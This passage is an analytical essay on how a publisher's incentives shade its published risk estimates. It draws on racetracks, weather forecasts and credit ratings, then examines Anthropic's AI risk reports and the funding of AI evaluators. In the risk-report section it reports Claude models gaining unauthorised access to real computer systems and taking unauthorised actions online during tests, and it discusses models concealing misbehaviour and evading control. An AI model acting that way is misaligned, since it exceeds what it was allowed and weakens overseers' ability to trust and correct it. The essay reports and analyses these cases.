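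The size of the gain is the least certain part of the study. In 2018 the researchers estimated that up to 10% of some tracks' gambling revenue came from professionals exploiting the misleading line. The revision raises the maximum to 20%. When the researchers let the professionals in the model use extra information, such as the weather and the length of the race, the share rose to between 31 and 68%. Rebates are confidential, so all these figures assume that tracks choose the most profitable rebate. The model puts professionals' share of betting at 18.1%, close to a trade association's estimate of just under 20%. But this match is weak evidence of how much tracks earn from the misleading line, because professionals might bet that much even if every morning line were accurate.

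### Rain forecasts and annoyed viewers

Fear of complaints might also explain why The Weather Channel overstated small chances of rain. Suppose viewers mind a forecast that was too low *w* times as much as one that was too high. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is *p* and wants to cause as little annoyance as possible minimises

*wp*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²,

and so publishes *q* = *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*). To turn the true 5.5% chance behind the channel's same-day 20% forecasts into 20%, *w* has to be about 4.3.

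The same value of *w* would turn a 50% chance into 81%, which doesn't fit the accurate mid-range forecasts that Bickel and Kim found. Annoyance can explain the record only if viewers mainly resent rain on days they expected to be dry. That is plausible, since someone who hears 50% has already been warned.

The seasonal evidence for this is weaker than it first seems. In the warm months of 2005, same-day forecasts were an average of 8.6 percentage points too high, compared with 2.9 points in the cool months, and people have more outdoor plans to spoil in summer. But over the whole period, the same-day forecasts, which human forecasters had edited, and the forecasts for eight days ahead, which came almost entirely from software, were both too high by an average of 5.2 points.

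The pattern didn't last either. For next-day forecasts, the warm-season excess fell from 6.4 points in the first study to 0.6 in Bickel and colleagues' study of many more places in 2008 to 2010, while the cool-season excess rose from 1.4 points to 3.2. Viewers probably didn't stop disliking summer rain within three years, but the channel may have changed how it produced its forecasts.

### A general model of shading

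The earlier formula for a forecaster with a stake extends to any publisher who gains from a low number. As before, *p* is the belief and *q* the published number. Let each unit by which the publisher lowers the number bring a gain of *g*, such as extra sales, and let inaccuracy cost *k*(*q* − *p*)², which covers everything the publisher may suffer for being wrong, including lost customers and lawsuits. The most profitable number is then

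*q* = *p* − *g*/(2*k*).

If *g*/(2*k*) is 0.4 percentage points, a publisher who believes a risk is 1% publishes 0.6%, and one who believes it is 20% publishes 19.6%. The published number is 40% below the publisher's belief in the first case and only 2% below it in the second.

Now let the cost of inaccuracy fall while the gain stays the same:

| Cost of inaccuracy | Published number if the belief is 1% | Published number if the belief is 0.5% |
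|---|---|---|
| 10*k* | 0.96% | 0.46% |
| *k* | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| *k*/2 | 0.2% | 0% |
| *k*/4 | 0% | 0% |

A reader who knows the shift can add it back to recover the publisher's belief, but only if the published number is above zero. In the last row, publishers who believe 0.5% and 1% both publish zero, so a reader can't tell which of the two a publisher believes. As *k* approaches zero, publishers end up publishing zero for every belief, however high.

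If *g* is negative, the publisher gains from a higher number and publishes a belief of 1% as 1.4%. Averaging that with the first publisher's 0.6% would recover the 1%, but only because the two shifts are the same size. If the second publisher's stake were half as large, the figures would be 0.6% and 1.2%, and their average of 0.9% would be too low.

Racetracks don't fit this formula exactly, because a track's extra income grows with the square of the error rather than in proportion to it. If misled customers leave fast enough, the track does best with an accurate line. Otherwise, even small errors raise its profit, and larger ones raise it further until the added income no longer makes up for the lost customers.

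### When readers don't know the stake

In the model so far, readers accept the published number. Suppose instead that they know the publisher subtracts 0.4 points, so they add 0.4 back. The shading no longer fools anyone, but if the publisher stopped, readers would take an honest 1% to mean 1.4%. The publisher therefore keeps shading so that readers understand it correctly. It still suffers the consequences of publishing an inaccurate number but gains nothing from it.

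Readers seldom know exactly how much a publisher gains from the number it publishes. *Reporting Bias* (Fischer and Verrecchia, 2000) covers a similar case, in which company managers can distort an earnings report and investors are unsure how much the managers gain from a higher share price. Similarly, a low risk estimate may come from a publisher who believes the risk is low or from one with a large stake in a low number, so readers should move their own estimates only part of the way toward it.

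For example, suppose publishers' beliefs about a risk have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and so does the shading they would choose if readers accepted every number. Suppose also that the two are independent and normally distributed. Sensible readers will then change their estimate by about 0.68 points for each one-point difference in the published number. This response, *β*, solves *β* = 1/(1 + *β*²). It would be only 0.5 if publishers shaded as much as they would for fully trusting readers, but they gain less from shading when readers are sceptical, so they do less of it. Honest publishers still suffer, because readers discount their numbers too.

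*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) covers the case in which the publisher can say anything at no cost, so that *k* is zero, and readers know exactly what the publisher wants. If a risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the publisher wants readers to believe a figure five points below the truth, readers can trust a rough category but not an exact number, because the publisher would always name a number lower than the true one. The most informative arrangement has three categories, with boundaries at about 53% and 87%.

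A publisher who knows that the risk is 60% would like readers to believe 55%. If the publisher names the middle category, readers will estimate 70%, its midpoint. If the publisher names the lowest, they will estimate 27%, which is further from 55%, so the publisher tells the truth. The lowest category has to cover more than half the range, or the publisher would claim it too often. If the publisher wants readers to be 25 points or more below the truth, no set of categories keeps the publisher truthful, and readers learn nothing.

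Green and colleagues rejected this theory for racetracks because readers who knew about the bias would correct for it, and casual bettors apparently don't. They assumed instead that some bettors are gullible. The 2018 version gives a reason these bettors might stay gullible. Competing forecasts or sceptical readers can limit the damage from a biased source, but each track publishes the only morning line for its races, and visitors have no record of past lines to make them suspicious.

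### What keeps a number close to belief

A published number stays close to what its publisher believes when the publisher loses if the number is wrong, outcomes are frequent, and informed rivals can act on errors. The football bookmakers Levitt studied largely met all three conditions, and their lines were off by about two percentage points. Racetracks provide examples of how each condition can fail.

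The quantity *k* measures a loss from being wrong. A track with an inaccurate morning line may eventually lose some customers, but in the meantime it can earn more from professionals. Its immediate incentive is therefore to be less accurate, and only its concern for future business gives it a reason to be more accurate.

Readers can discover errors in published odds when outcomes are frequent. Tracks typically run seven to ten races a day, so evidence builds up quickly. But that evidence was of little use until the researchers began saving the morning lines, just as Bickel and Kim had to record The Weather Channel's forecasts every day because the company kept no archive.

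Informed rivals can correct a number without waiting for a long record if they can profit from doing so. At the track, their bets correct the final odds. In the two-horse example, those bets bring the average returns closer together, from 96 and 64 cents to 87 and 71 cents. But the rivals can't bet against the morning line, and their profits come from casual bettors, not the track. A track pays rebates to attract them, while a bookmaker often restricts customers who win too much.

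## Risk estimates published by AI developers

AI developers rate the risk of catastrophes that have never happened. Anthropic has published the fullest set of these ratings.

### What Anthropic has rated

The series began in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, considered whether misaligned behaviour by the company's models might contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic has now rated this risk four times:

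| Published | Models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

In the February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", the risk from novel weapons "low", and the risk that its models would help someone produce known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

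A risk label can stay the same even when much else changes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) concerned a model that the company considered significantly more capable than any before it and that worked with less supervision. Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring and security, and said the same standard of care would not be good enough for more capable models.

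The company raised the rating to "low" in August because it had become less sure of its arguments for the old rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but added that those arguments "likely still support" the old rating.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after a misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for both sets of tests.

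The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic could ever have rated the total risk "very low". The company rated one part of that total, the risk that somebody deliberately builds a hidden fault into a model, as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic may have been using "low" more loosely there, since in February it summed up all four threats as "low" after rating three of them "very low". If so, "low" has two meanings, and readers have to guess which one applies.

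### Marginal risk, industry-wide risk and the cost-benefit test

In February, Anthropic applied its ratings for sabotage, automated research and novel weapons to two quantities. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models. Absolute, or industry-wide, risk is what the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

The marginal risk of a model, meaning the risk it adds to what other models already pose, can be tiny even in a dangerous industry. Suppose five companies sell models that would each give an attacker the same help. If one company turns an attacker away, the attacker can go to the other four, so withdrawing any single model would barely reduce the risk. Each company could truthfully report a marginal risk near zero.

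The industry-wide measure closes that loophole, but it describes a hypothetical industry in which every developer is as careful as Anthropic. A developer with weaker safeguards doesn't affect either rating, so neither is an estimate of the risk from the actual AI industry.

Both ratings also leave out the possibility that a leading company helps its competitors build dangerous models sooner, by showing what is possible and attracting investment. Anthropic discussed this effect separately as a caveat that was hard to analyse, and was unsure whether faster progress would raise or lower the total risk.

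Anthropic then concluded that its development and sale of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It weighed the four verbal risk ratings against what it can do as a leading developer, such as safety research, advising policymakers and giving non-profits discounts of 70 to 75%. It did not convert the two sides into a common unit. Anthropic said its argument might have to rely more on the benefits if the risks rose. A low risk rating is therefore useful to the company, because it makes the size of the benefits less important.

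### How the August rating fits together

In August, Anthropic set out a more formal method for misalignment. It defined the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour after all protective measures, and divided it by kind of fault. For each kind,

risk = chance that the fault occurs × harm to expect if it does × share of the harm left unmitigated.

The company then argued for most of these factors in words:

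| Kind of fault | Occurrence and harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Thezvi points out that the formula is true by definition and helps only if somebody can measure its terms. Its advantage over a bare rating is that a critic can dispute one factor at a time.

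Multiplying these verbal estimates gives a wide range of results. In the middle row, for example, if "very unlikely" means between 1 and 10%, and "somewhat likely" mitigation leaves between 25 and 45% of the harm, the product lies between 0.25 and 4.5%. That is an 18-fold range before anyone has estimated the harm. These percentages are illustrative, but they are consistent with the wording.

The factors are also not independent. Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to be good at concealing misbehaviour, and the company acknowledged that several other claims would fail if that one did. Suppose the claim has a 90% chance of being right, and that if it is right, a severe fault has a 1% chance of existing and 20% of the harm would go unmitigated. If the claim is wrong, those figures rise to 10% and 80%.

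Averaging each factor separately gives a 1.9% chance of a fault and a 26% unmitigated share, which multiply to 0.49%. The correct answer is 0.98%, twice as high, because the fault is most likely to exist in the case where the protections work worst. Thezvi makes a similar objection to the "somewhat likely" in the middle row. A fault that is everywhere and still unknown has already got past the company's checks, so there is less reason to expect the company to contain it.

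### Where the reports contain numbers

The August report doesn't strictly define its labels either, as thezvi notes. The numbers in Anthropic's reports measure other things.

The closest thing to a published probability is an estimate of the risk from novel biological weapons. By thezvi's account, Anthropic divided the threat into three stages. It estimated a 1 to 10% chance that a given potential attacker makes a serious attempt, a 1 to 10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than Covid-19, and a 5 to 20% chance that a successful weapon is used within a decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one attacker. The overall figures thezvi reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, are ten times higher, which would fit about ten potential attackers. Thezvi asks how many attackers Anthropic had in mind and thinks several of the ranges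 are too low.

These figures describe the whole threat, not the part that Claude adds, so they don't define "low" either. But even a small percentage can mean large expected damage. One in 50 per decade averages 0.2% a year. In February, Anthropic cited an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so a 0.2% annual chance of a similar event means expected damage of $32 billion a year. If AI raised that chance by a tenth, expected damage would rise by about $3 billion a year, and by ten times as much for the larger disasters that Anthropic has in mind. A cost-benefit test would need figures of this kind.

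Developers also publish scores that measure what models can do, not how likely a catastrophe is. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a set of research tasks. Anthropic would have ruled out parity with an entry-level researcher if the score had been below 0.6. The company kept its "very low" rating for automated research, relying partly on its staff survey. In August, Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of the problems in a set taken from Anthropic's own past research. The company thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%.

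Anthropic has some estimates that it hasn't published. In a footnote to its February report, the company says it sometimes makes rough calculations of expected damages when deciding which threats to study. On automated research, it wrote that staff "do not have consensus on a specific likelihood", and it repeated this in August. Disagreement is a respectable reason not to publish a single figure, but a range can express disagreement too. A statement such as "staff estimates ran from 0.01% to 2%" would be more informative than "very low".

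### Why the ratings are hard to check

Football betting lines stay fairly accurate because bookmakers lose money on errors, games are frequent, and skilled bettors exploit mistakes. All three conditions hold much less strongly for a catastrophe rating.

A few years without a catastrophe are little evidence that a developer's low risk estimate is right. If a developer means 0.1% a year by "very low" and a critic thinks the true figure is 1%, five years without a catastrophe are 99.5% likely if the developer is right and 95.1% likely if the critic is. Those five years favour the developer's figure by a factor of only 1.05. It would take about 250 years without a catastrophe to favour it by ten to one, and the models would have changed long before then.

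A risk rating's premises are easier to test than the rating itself. Anthropic's February rating for chemical and biological weapons relied partly on filters that block dangerous requests. The company later found that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters had not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors tested and rated its models, which it had not considered in February. In August it changed the February rating from "very low" to "low", although it had found no clearly concerning misuse. An outsider who had known about the gap could have challenged the rating months earlier.

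Near misses can also be expressed as rates. Thezvi notes that a review of 141,006 test runs with unintended internet access found the three intrusions into real systems, a rate of about one in 47,000. The rate applies only to tests with safeguards switched off, and an intrusion is much less serious than a catastrophe. But if a developer published such rates regularly, readers could compare them across models.

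If a developer's model caused a catastrophe, the developer would suffer most of the same losses whatever risk estimate it had published. In the formula for shading, *k* excludes those losses because it covers only losses that depend on the accuracy of the number. Fear of catastrophe therefore gives a company a strong reason to prevent one but a much weaker reason to publish its honest estimate of the chance. A company that had called the risk "very low" could also point out after a catastrophe that it had never called one impossible.

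Informed rivals cannot bet against a risk report, and the public versions leave out some of the evidence. Outside critics can still publish objections. METR thought the February report did not adequately support its rating for automated research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the August argument under terms that let Anthropic veto publication.

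### What other developers publish

OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harms, but its best-known release decisions have depended on what a model can do. In August 2026, Axios reported that the company was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. This doesn't tell a reader how likely OpenAI thought those capabilities were, since it would be true whether the company put the chance at 5% or 60%.

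Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra protection could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company tests whether its models are approaching these levels.

Ratings of this sort are easier to check than Anthropic's, because another laboratory can repeat a test of what a model can do. But they cover only capability, while the chance of a catastrophe also depends on how many people would try to cause one, whether the safeguards would stop them and how much damage they could do. Anthropic tries to cover all of this in its reports, which is one reason they contain so much judgment.

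### Low risk now, high risk later

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. Five months later, Anthropic rated the risks from its own models as low or very low.

These statements can both be honest. Suppose the risk from AI is 0.2% this year and doubles every year as models improve and spread. The chance of a catastrophe within seven years is then about 23%, although the first year's risk could reasonably be called "low". Anthropic based its February ratings for automated research and novel weapons on the limited abilities of its models, so it expected the ratings to hold only for a while. In the most acute version of the research threat it described in August, AI systems speed up their own development until their effective scale grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in one year.

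A low rating and a 25% forecast would conflict if the company also claimed it could keep the risk low. For three days in April, Anthropic seemed to make that claim. The original Mythos Preview update said the company would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and added, "we also believe we have an achievable path to doing so."

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, objected that if Anthropic built powerful AI within the next five years, no path with more than a 10% chance of success would keep the existential risk from the company below 2%. Greenblatt thought that Anthropic would probably not cause an existential catastrophe but would impose a substantial risk of one, and that many of its employees believed the same.

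Anthropic replied that it had meant only the faults it had found in Mythos Preview. On April 10, it changed the sentence but not the rating. In the new version, Anthropic says that safeguards must improve faster "if we are to keep risks low", and claims an achievable path only to "significant improvement" on the faults already identified.

The mistake favoured the company, but one sentence is not enough to show a pattern, and Anthropic quickly corrected the sentence and recorded the change. Greenblatt could challenge the sentence because it made a definite claim that readers could compare with what Anthropic's staff had said elsewhere.

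The figures are easier to compare side by side:

| Estimate | Event | Period | Publisher's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" (Anthropic, August 2026) | Catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its current models | Models as of July 15, 2026 | A low rating supports continued development and sales |
| Up to 1 in 50 (Anthropic, August 2026) | Use of a novel weapon much worse than Covid-19 | Ten years | A low figure eases release; a high one justifies restrictions that annoy customers |
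| 25% (Amodei, September 2025) | AI going "really, really badly" | Not given | Alarm may bring attention and influence, or rules that limit the company |
| Above 2% on any path with better than 10% odds (Greenblatt, April 2026) | Existential catastrophe caused by Anthropic | Powerful AI within five years | No AI product to sell, but concern about AI helps fund safety research |

No two rows describe the same event over the same period. Until someone matches the events and periods, it makes no sense to subtract one estimate from another or to call Amodei inconsistent because 25% is more than "low".

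### The stake in a low rating and the stake in alarm

AI developers have a motive to rate their own models as low risk. A developer that gave its model a high risk rating would find it hard to convince regulators or its own staff that it should sell the model. Even a moderate rating would raise the question of whether the model's benefits outweigh its risks.

Critics of the industry often suspect that developers have a motive to make the risk sound high. A warning that AI could end civilisation also advertises how powerful AI is. It draws press coverage and may attract investors who want a share of such an important technology. The Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) covers the warnings in Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, in which the company presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks.

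Alarm can also lead to rules that benefit large developers. A safety law that costs every developer $10 million a year would barely affect a company with billions in revenue, but it might make a start-up give up. Anthropic has supported SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, and has advised policymakers on export controls, which can hold back foreign competitors. It believes that working with leading models gives it more credibility on such questions than it would otherwise have "and deserve".

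A developer gains from a low risk estimate for its own current products and a high one for the industry's future. Together, the two estimates support the argument that AI is dangerous, that careful companies should therefore lead its development, and that this company is careful. The two motives don't cancel out, because they affect different estimates. Averaging the estimates therefore wouldn't help, as it could if two publishers had opposite stakes in the same number.

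A company that entered the field because it believed both statements would also publish them. Anthropic says its position as a leading developer isn't "something to be preserved at all costs", but that losing it would mean losing a rare chance to do good. Readers can't tell from the ratings alone whether a company is sincere or promoting itself. Its conduct when honesty is against its interests is better evidence.

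Anthropic said in August that its research was significantly faster but that AI had not yet doubled its pace, which is the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it was plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, though the risk was still low. Anthropic's more modest claim is slight evidence against the theory that it inflates its risk ratings to look powerful. The claim does fit the motive for a low rating, because crossing the threshold would require the company to do more about safety.

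### Disclosures that cost something

The best evidence against a simple profit motive is how much embarrassing material the August report contains. In it, Anthropic admitted to the missing filters and to several errors in training its models, including one it had made before. Thezvi, who had been sceptical of such reports, concluded that the company had revealed a good deal that it did not have to.

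The filter case is especially informative because the problem was internal and Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about it. The company used another of its models to search the roughly 133 million messages exchanged between the contractors and the models for dangerous biological content, and it marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. They still reported that the discovery made other, similar gaps more likely, which a company would not say to reassure customers.

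Disclosure of the cybersecurity incidents is weaker evidence, because a company that expects bad news to come out benefits from announcing it first. The owners of the affected systems might have disclosed the incidents themselves, and the UK AI Security Institute reported its own case.

Readers also can't tell what Anthropic left out. The company had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the report with internal documents and published the resulting review. The review called the section candid and largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed all details of an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. Publishing those criticisms went against Anthropic's interests. But Anthropic trained the model, so the review was not independent, and the company has not disclosed the incident's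 details.

Anthropic probably sacrificed little by not releasing Model 2. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell, and that Model 2 was one of them. Its staff use the model heavily, so the company still benefits from it.

In April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, its most capable model, only to selected customers and gave up whatever it would have earned from a general release. The restriction attracted a lot of attention, which may have made up for some of the lost revenue. The decision that cost the company sales also helped keep the model's risk rating low, because Anthropic could leave the risks from general public use out of its assessment.

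Counting admitted failures is a poor way to compare companies' safety, because the most secretive company would rank as the safest. According to The Next Web, no competitor has published anything comparable to Anthropic's disclosures about failures in its own safeguards. Anthropic therefore supplies most of the evidence that critics use against it, while critics have much less evidence to use against a developer that publishes nothing.

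## Evaluators who depend on the companies they assess

An outside evaluator can have a stake in the result even though it doesn't sell the model it tests. If it charges developers for its work, it may want another contract. It may own shares in a developer, or rely on donors who do. Its staff may hope to work for a developer one day.

An evaluator with none of these ties still depends on the company for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers take part voluntarily and negotiate confidential, one-off contracts. Most evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. To see an unreleased model, its private reasoning or the company's internal tests, an evaluator needs the developer's permission, and needs it again for the next model. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research,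 two evaluators that depend on developers' permission in this way.

Access to a developer's models can be worth a lot to an evaluator even if the developer never pays it anything. Suppose an evaluator raises $2 million a year for research that requires access to unreleased models, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that access from 10% to 30%. The harsh report then costs the evaluator $400,000 on average.

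### Credit ratings and the kindest of three raters

Economists have studied this problem most closely in credit ratings. Companies borrow by issuing bonds, and agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade the bonds from AAA downwards according to the risk of default. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers. Issuers want high grades because they can then borrow more cheaply, and they can choose which agencies to hire.

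An issuer's choice of which rating to publish can bias published ratings even if every rater is honest. Suppose a bond has a 4% chance of default. The evidence is unclear, so each of three raters is equally likely to estimate 2%, 4% or 6%, independently of the others. Each rater is right on average. The issuer collects all three estimates and publishes the lowest.

The chance that none of the three says 2% is (2/3)³, or 8 in 27, so the issuer can publish 2% in the other 19 cases. In one case in 27 all three say 6%, and in the remaining seven the lowest estimate is 4%. The average published estimate is therefore

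(19 × 2% + 7 × 4% + 1 × 6%)/27 = 2.67%,

which is a third below the truth. Economists call this ratings shopping. It gets worse when the issuer asks more raters or when the raters disagree more:

| Raters asked | Average published estimate if raters say 2%, 4% or 6% | Average if they say 3%, 4% or 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 4.00% |
| 2 | 3.11% | 3.56% |
| 3 | 2.67% | 3.33% |
| 5 | 2.27% | 3.14% |

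In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modeled issuers who collect several ratings and publish the most favorable. They concluded that this shopping does the most damage with complicated securities, because honest raters disagree about them most.

A reader who knew that the issuer had asked three raters could correct the published estimate by adding 1.33 points, the average understatement, but issuers seldom disclose the ratings they rejected. Shopping also makes the raters' published records misleading. Anyone who compared one rater's published estimates with actual defaults would find an average estimate of 2.67% and a default rate of 4%. They might conclude that the rater was shading its estimates, even though the full set, including the unpublished ones, would be accurate.

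Honest raters also lose income when their estimates are high. If the issuer pays only for the rating it publishes and breaks ties at random, a rater who says 2% gets paid 70% of the time, compared with 26% for a rater who says 4% and 4% for one who says 6%. Raters who notice this have a reason to lower their estimates before the issuer chooses one.

### What happened when issuers began to pay

In 1974, S&P switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging corporate bond issuers, as Moody's already did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's on average before the switch, then rose until the two no longer differed. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, differences between bonds could not explain the result.

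S&P raised its ratings only where it had most to gain, on bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or whose credit quality was lower. A general change of method would probably have affected the other bonds too. The comparison shows that the source of the money changed the ratings, but not which set of ratings was more accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh while investors were paying.

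In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. Banks created these by bundling loans and bonds, many of them backed by mortgages, and dividing each bundle into slices. The top slice had first claim on the income and usually received an AAA rating. One leading agency used a model to calculate how large that slice could safely be, and then often allowed a larger one. The adjustments were biggest where the model had allowed the smallest AAA slices, and the CDOs with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

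Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA. When Griffin and Tang accounted for both this lower standard and the analysts' departures from the agency's model, the average AAA slice had the protection appropriate to a BBB rating, three letter grades lower. The analysts may sincerely have thought the model too strict, but the later downgrades suggest that their judgment made the ratings less accurate.

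Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that CDO slices rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than AAA slices with only one rating. If issuers had only shopped for ratings, hiding the unfavorable ones, the slices with one rating should have been riskier. The agencies seem to have matched each other's leniency to win business.

### The reward for finding danger

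An evaluator can also gain from a high estimate. Suppose the same three honest raters are estimating the risk from an AI model, and newspapers cover only the highest figure. The average figure in the news is then 5.33%, as far above the truth as the issuer's was below it. Something similar can happen within one organisation. If an evaluator runs ten tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm to publicise.

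Donations can create pressure in the same direction. METR says its mission is to find evidence about AI risks so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes, and it warns that humanity could lose control of AI. People who share that worry are likely to donate, and they might give less if METR kept finding nothing to worry about. METR's *Why donate?* lists, among other work, a report on whether AI agents inside the leading companies might operate beyond their developers' control.

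Commercial evaluators also benefit when customers and governments are worried enough to buy tests. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders scrutinise AI far less than they should, and recommend more audits and more funding for them. The argument may well be right, but readers should know that many of the contributors work for organisations that could expect some of that business.

Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI evaluators the way Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of fees. Some of METR's findings are evidence against a simple preference for alarming results. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low. In a 2025 experiment, it found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 19%, although the programmers thought the tools had made them faster. METR includes this experiment in its appeal to donors. Surprising results also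 attract attention, so the example shows only that METR doesn't need frightening results to raise money.

An evaluator that depends on both a developer's goodwill and worried donors could please both in the same way as developers, by giving low estimates of the risk from current models and high estimates of the risk from the industry's future.

### Few evaluators and hardly any track record

Credit agencies have rated many thousands of bonds, and researchers can count the defaults. AI evaluators have no comparable record. Brundage and colleagues estimate that, outside the AI companies, only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on assessing the most advanced models. They put METR's staff at about 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20.

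In a small field, a developer can't easily collect ten expert opinions and publish only one, but each evaluator depends more on each developer. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator that lost access to one of them might lose a large part of its work. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, where auditors relied on a few large clients.

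Developers can also influence the result by limiting what an evaluator tests, how long it has and what it publishes. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and sometimes get only days. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers. If outsiders don't know whom a company consulted, they can't ask whether any of the results went unpublished.

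Evaluators seldom publish a probability that anyone could score later. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, for example, METR called the reasoning "mostly clear with a few issues" and the redactions justified "on balance". This is partly because of the claims they review. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

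### Who pays the evaluators

The main evaluators have made different choices about money from developers.

METR is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. But developers give it large amounts of free use of their models. METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, has said that it must compete with those companies for staff. Refusing their money therefore makes METR more dependent on donors, and its employees could often find work at the companies they assess.

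**Apollo Research**, which specialises in testing whether models deceive people, takes the opposite view of fees. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations whose models it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. These rules remove the most direct incentives, but Apollo may still want more work from the same clients.

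Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million in a round led by Redpoint Ventures and Sequoia Capital, which has also invested in OpenAI. Irregular's co-founder Dan Lahav co-wrote *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Science* about how much testing regulators should demand, and declared his equity in the company there. A company that sells tests gains if the rules require many expensive ones. But the article recommends starting with cheap tests and moving to costlier ones only if the results are unclear or worrying, so its conclusion doesn't obviously serve that interest. Another author declared funding from Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder.

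**Epoch AI**, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and builds tests, takes money from both donors and AI companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022, around 95% of the listed donations with a stated amount. Epoch has also done paid or contractual work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as for investors and governments. It invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks because it expects its work to matter most if those companies do well. The holdings are part of a diversified portfolio, but they give Epoch a small financial stake in the progress it measures.

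Government institutes rely mainly on taxes. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff, and that its American counterpart has far less. Neither needs fees from developers, though both have tested unreleased models with the developers' cooperation. A government that hopes to attract AI companies may prefer not to embarrass them, but an institute that finds serious dangers has a better case for its budget. The British institute publishes only part of its methods and findings, though more than most governments do.

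### When the donors are investors

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that having a charity between an investor and an evaluator doesn't make the evaluator independent. He says the same few billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021 and later gave Epoch AI $600,000.

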